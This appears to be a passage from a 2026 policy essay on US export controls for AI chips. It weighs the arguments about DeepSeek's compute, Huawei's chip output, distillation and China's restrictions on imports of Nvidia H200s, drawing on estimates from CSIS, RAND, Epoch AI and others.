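### Will states cooperate?

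Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's reaction to the three bills that July. This unsurprising reaction shows what is wrong with the Nunn–Lugar precedent. The United States wasn't trying to stop Russia from having the uranium it helped Russia guard. A shared register of AI chips would expose sales to Chinese companies as well as to terrorists, so China would be helping to enforce controls against itself. To fill in its part honestly, China would have to declare the smuggled chips it already has.

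*Superintelligence Strategy* calls for China to safeguard its own chips, which would be easier. China could do that without showing Washington a list, and it has its own reasons to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. The United States can keep better records of American chips without Beijing's help, but it needs that help with Chinese chips. If Huawei one day moves to sell thousands of AI chips to a pariah state, American licences and firmware won't apply to them, and it will be up to Beijing to stop the sale. Chinese officials may be less willing to do so if they have come to see chip tracking as a weapon against China.

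## The case against the controls, and the evidence

Most opponents of chip controls argue with Washington and say little about Wang, who never defended the controls at length. The best known is Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The reasoning is that Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's AI chips will buy Huawei's instead of writing software for American hardware and helping to pay for American research. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, defended chip sales to China on similar grounds.

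The think tank Brookings made a different argument in its commentary *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). It argued that American labs with plenty of chips have little reason to use them efficiently, while DeepSeek's engineers had no choice, and that when China eventually makes its own leading-edge chips, it will have efficient methods as well. Brookings concluded that the United States should invest at home and try to outrun China. Wang's own recommendations were similar, since he usually asked for more data, power and chips for Americans.

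The commentary came out about a week after Wang said on CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, and it called suggestions of undisclosed computing power "as yet unsubstantiated". It didn't name Wang, but it is the closest these critics came to replying to him directly.

The Chinese government has called American chip controls a threat to global supply chains, but its own restrictions on importing the same chips weaken that objection.

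### War talk and defence contracts

Some people object to Wang's talk of an "AI war" more than to any chip policy. They think it makes a dangerous race more likely, because Chinese leaders who hear that the United States means to win will spend more and cooperate less. Wang's answer, in his 2025 conversation at CSIS, was that China was already racing. He said the Communist Party had planned since 2017 or 2018 to use AI to leapfrog Western militaries, and that the Chinese military had more than 81 contracts with AI companies in 2024. That is fair evidence of China's ambitions, but a Chinese official could have made a similar argument about the United States, since Scale's Thunderforge project was building AI agents for American war planners at the time.

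Critics also point to Scale's defence contracts as a motive. Wang's own investors and staff seem to have raised the military work with him most directly. He told CSIS that some investors were sceptical of the Pentagon contracts and that some employees left over them, but these objections had nothing to do with chips.

The contracts gave Wang an obvious interest in more Pentagon spending on AI and data, his most frequent request, but much less of an interest in chip controls. The controls earned Scale nothing directly, although its customers included DeepSeek's American rivals. Wang told Schneider that Scale could have grown far more easily outside national security. Nvidia has more at stake. Technopolis News cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the remote access rule could cost the company between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year.

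### Does a shortage of chips hold Chinese labs back?

Brookings was right to be impressed by DeepSeek's engineering. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that Western researchers reproduced its methods. Many of those methods suit chips with slow links, the same limit that the first US rule imposed on the H800. So scarcity probably did steer DeepSeek's research.

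RAND replies that efficiency gains come anyway. By its figures, better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months for twelve years. That is a 262,000-fold reduction, and most of it came before the controls began. RAND also argues that if scarcity drove innovation, start-ups with little compute would lead the field. This is less convincing, because start-ups usually lack money and staff as well as chips, while DeepSeek lacked only chips. A better reply is that DeepSeek published its methods, so an American lab with ten times the chips can use them too.

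Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, defended the controls in an essay the same week as the Brookings commentary. He wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older at a much lower cost, as quoted in Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. He also put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, as quoted on the forum page *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. If it was $30 million, then on RAND's trend the same result should cost $13 million to $16 million seven to ten months later. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million, which beats the trend by a factor of two or three if the two figures cover the same expenses. That is very good work, but it doesn't suggest that large amounts of compute have stopped mattering.

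CSIS cites estimates that available compute grows 4.6-fold a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, for a combined annual gain of 13.8-fold. At that rate, a chip shortage that left a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute but the same algorithms would put it roughly ten or eleven months behind them.

DeepSeek fits this fairly well. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated, in a figure CSIS also cites, that it had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation: 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. If so, Wang was right about the total but wrong about the type of most of the chips. RAND puts the H100's computing performance at 6.7 times the H20's, so DeepSeek's chips together had the computing power of about 24,500 H100s. RAND also says that the leading American labs each had hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. A rival with 200,000 H100s would have had about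 eight times DeepSeek's compute. From these crude inputs, the calculation gives a lag of nine or ten months, which is within Amodei's range.

Critics can fairly answer that nine or ten months is a small lead for such a large chip shortage. Its value depends on whether a lead in AI compounds, as Wang thought it might. The lag also understates the shortage, because a lab needs chips to serve its users and run experiments as well as to train its best model. McGuire wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint.

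In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, so Chinese labs remain in the race despite the chip shortage. But this result reflects leaky controls, since Chinese companies were renting a large share of their advanced compute abroad. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the publication that the training may have happened in data centres outside China. "Every" may be too strong, but if even half of these models were trained on Blackwells, their quality is weak evidence of what Chinese labs could do without American chips.

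Distillation could also explain why the gap is so small. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Its model gains some of the stronger model's abilities without the developer having to repeat the research behind them, and chip controls don't prevent this. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing it. If distillation accounts for most of DeepSeek's progress, DeepSeek is a poor example of scarcity fostering innovation, because it was partly reusing work a richer lab had paid for.

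The size of the gap doesn't show how much distillation contributed. A lab that copies will trail by a few months because it has to wait for something to copy, but a lab that is short of chips will trail by a few months too. A better test would be whether Chinese labs fall further behind when American companies cut off the copying. If they do, distillation was helping them keep up. CSIS's finding that DeepSeek made real technical advances suggests that they wouldn't lose all their progress.

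### Do the controls speed up China's own chips?

Wang's 2024 warning about a three-to-one ratio is a simple test of this. He told Schneider that Huawei was then making about 100,000 AI chips a quarter and Nvidia about a million. He also said that Huawei's chip, the Ascend 910B, was about 80% as good as Nvidia's. By those figures, Huawei's 100,000 chips did the work of 80,000 of Nvidia's, and the ratio in compute was 12.5 to one in Nvidia's favor.

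Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. That is 3.9 Nvidia chips for every Huawei chip, close to the ratio that would alarm Wang. Huawei would reach that ratio if it made a third more chips.

In compute, though, Huawei has fallen further behind. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output has the processing power of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million. The ratio is 26 to one, about twice as wide as in 2024. The average Nvidia chip now has the processing power of nearly four H100s and the average Huawei chip about 0.6 of one, so Huawei's chips are about 15% as good as Nvidia's on paper, not the 80% Wang had claimed. To come within three to one, Huawei would have to produce almost nine times as much compute as it does. Wang's test made sense in 2024, when the chips were more alike, but anyone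 who applies it to chip counts today will raise the alarm far too early.

The critics have a point about Huawei's growth. In December 2025 McGuire, who supports the controls, assumed in his main forecast that Huawei would make 400,000 chips that year, and treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000, twice his main forecast. McGuire's conclusion still holds, because Huawei's share of compute is so small that doubling it makes little difference.

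Much of that growth depended on foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown showing that Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled these parts, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

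Critics argue that Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, which gives Huawei more money to expand. That is probably true, but Huawei's problem in 2026 is a shortage of memory, and more customers don't fix that quickly. The controls on chips increase demand for Huawei's products, but the controls on memory and chipmaking machines keep it from meeting all of that demand, and for now they hurt Huawei more than the chip controls help it.

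Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that China's existing advanced factories could produce tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if they made nothing else. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. Even so, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will remain around four years behind until 2030, because its manufacturer can't get the machines to make denser chips.

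Wang's remark about electricity also needs correcting. He told CSIS in 2025 that Huawei's newest system had about twice the compute of Nvidia's leading one and used five times the power, which he called "almost a perfect trade" for China. By those figures, Huawei's system uses about two and a half times as much electricity for the same job.

But Huawei's system also uses 384 chips to Nvidia's 72, so Huawei needs more than five times as many chips to do twice the work. China has electricity to spare but is short of chips. Huawei's whole output for 2026 would fill about 3,900 of these systems, while Nvidia's would fill about 82,000 of its own. Wang was right that power won't stop Huawei, but he left out the shortage of chips, which does.

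### Would sales keep China dependent on American chips?

Huang's argument depends on Chinese companies buying American chips if Washington lets them. The companies mostly want to. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. The Chinese government, however, does not want companies to buy American chips.

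Washington agreed to license the H20 in July 2025. By September, China's internet regulator had told leading technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*. McGuire thought this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That guess was reasonable and could soon be tested, because President Trump approved the much stronger H200 that December.

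Beijing also restricted the H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November. Counting each as one H100, the stockpile had roughly two thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Beijing is more likely to mean what it says about self-reliance than to have been holding out for a better offer, perhaps Blackwells, because it would hardly have left so much computing power in storage while Chinese companies were asking for it. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, also thinks that China would rather build demand for its own chips.

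Some H200s did reach China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies and that several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 chips each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, before it stopped shipping them. Ten thousand chips are enough for a large training run but far too few to make a company abandon Huawei.

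Huawei has gained from this. Its chairman, Eric Xu, said in the autumn that its chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report. Xu was relying on Huawei's own data, but Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market as Nvidia slips*, had already reported in June that Huawei and another Chinese chipmaker were set to dominate the market for AI servers. Because Beijing is turning away most of the competition, Huawei's sales are weak evidence that its chips are good, but they still fund the next generation of chips.

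The supporters' fears about the H200 didn't come true either. McGuire warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. China took only a small fraction of that number. Both he and Huang had treated the outcome as depending on Washington's decision.

Critics can say that the controls caused Beijing's attitude. Since October 2022 every Chinese buyer has known that Washington might cut off its supply, and a sensible government would respond by building an alternative. China was subsidising its chipmakers well before then, so it would have wanted independence anyway, though perhaps with less urgency and with more of its companies tied to Nvidia's software. But this is an argument against having started the controls, and it doesn't support lifting them now. If Beijing concluded in 2022 that American supply is unreliable, new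 licences won't change that. It can let in the American chips it needs only until Huawei can replace them.
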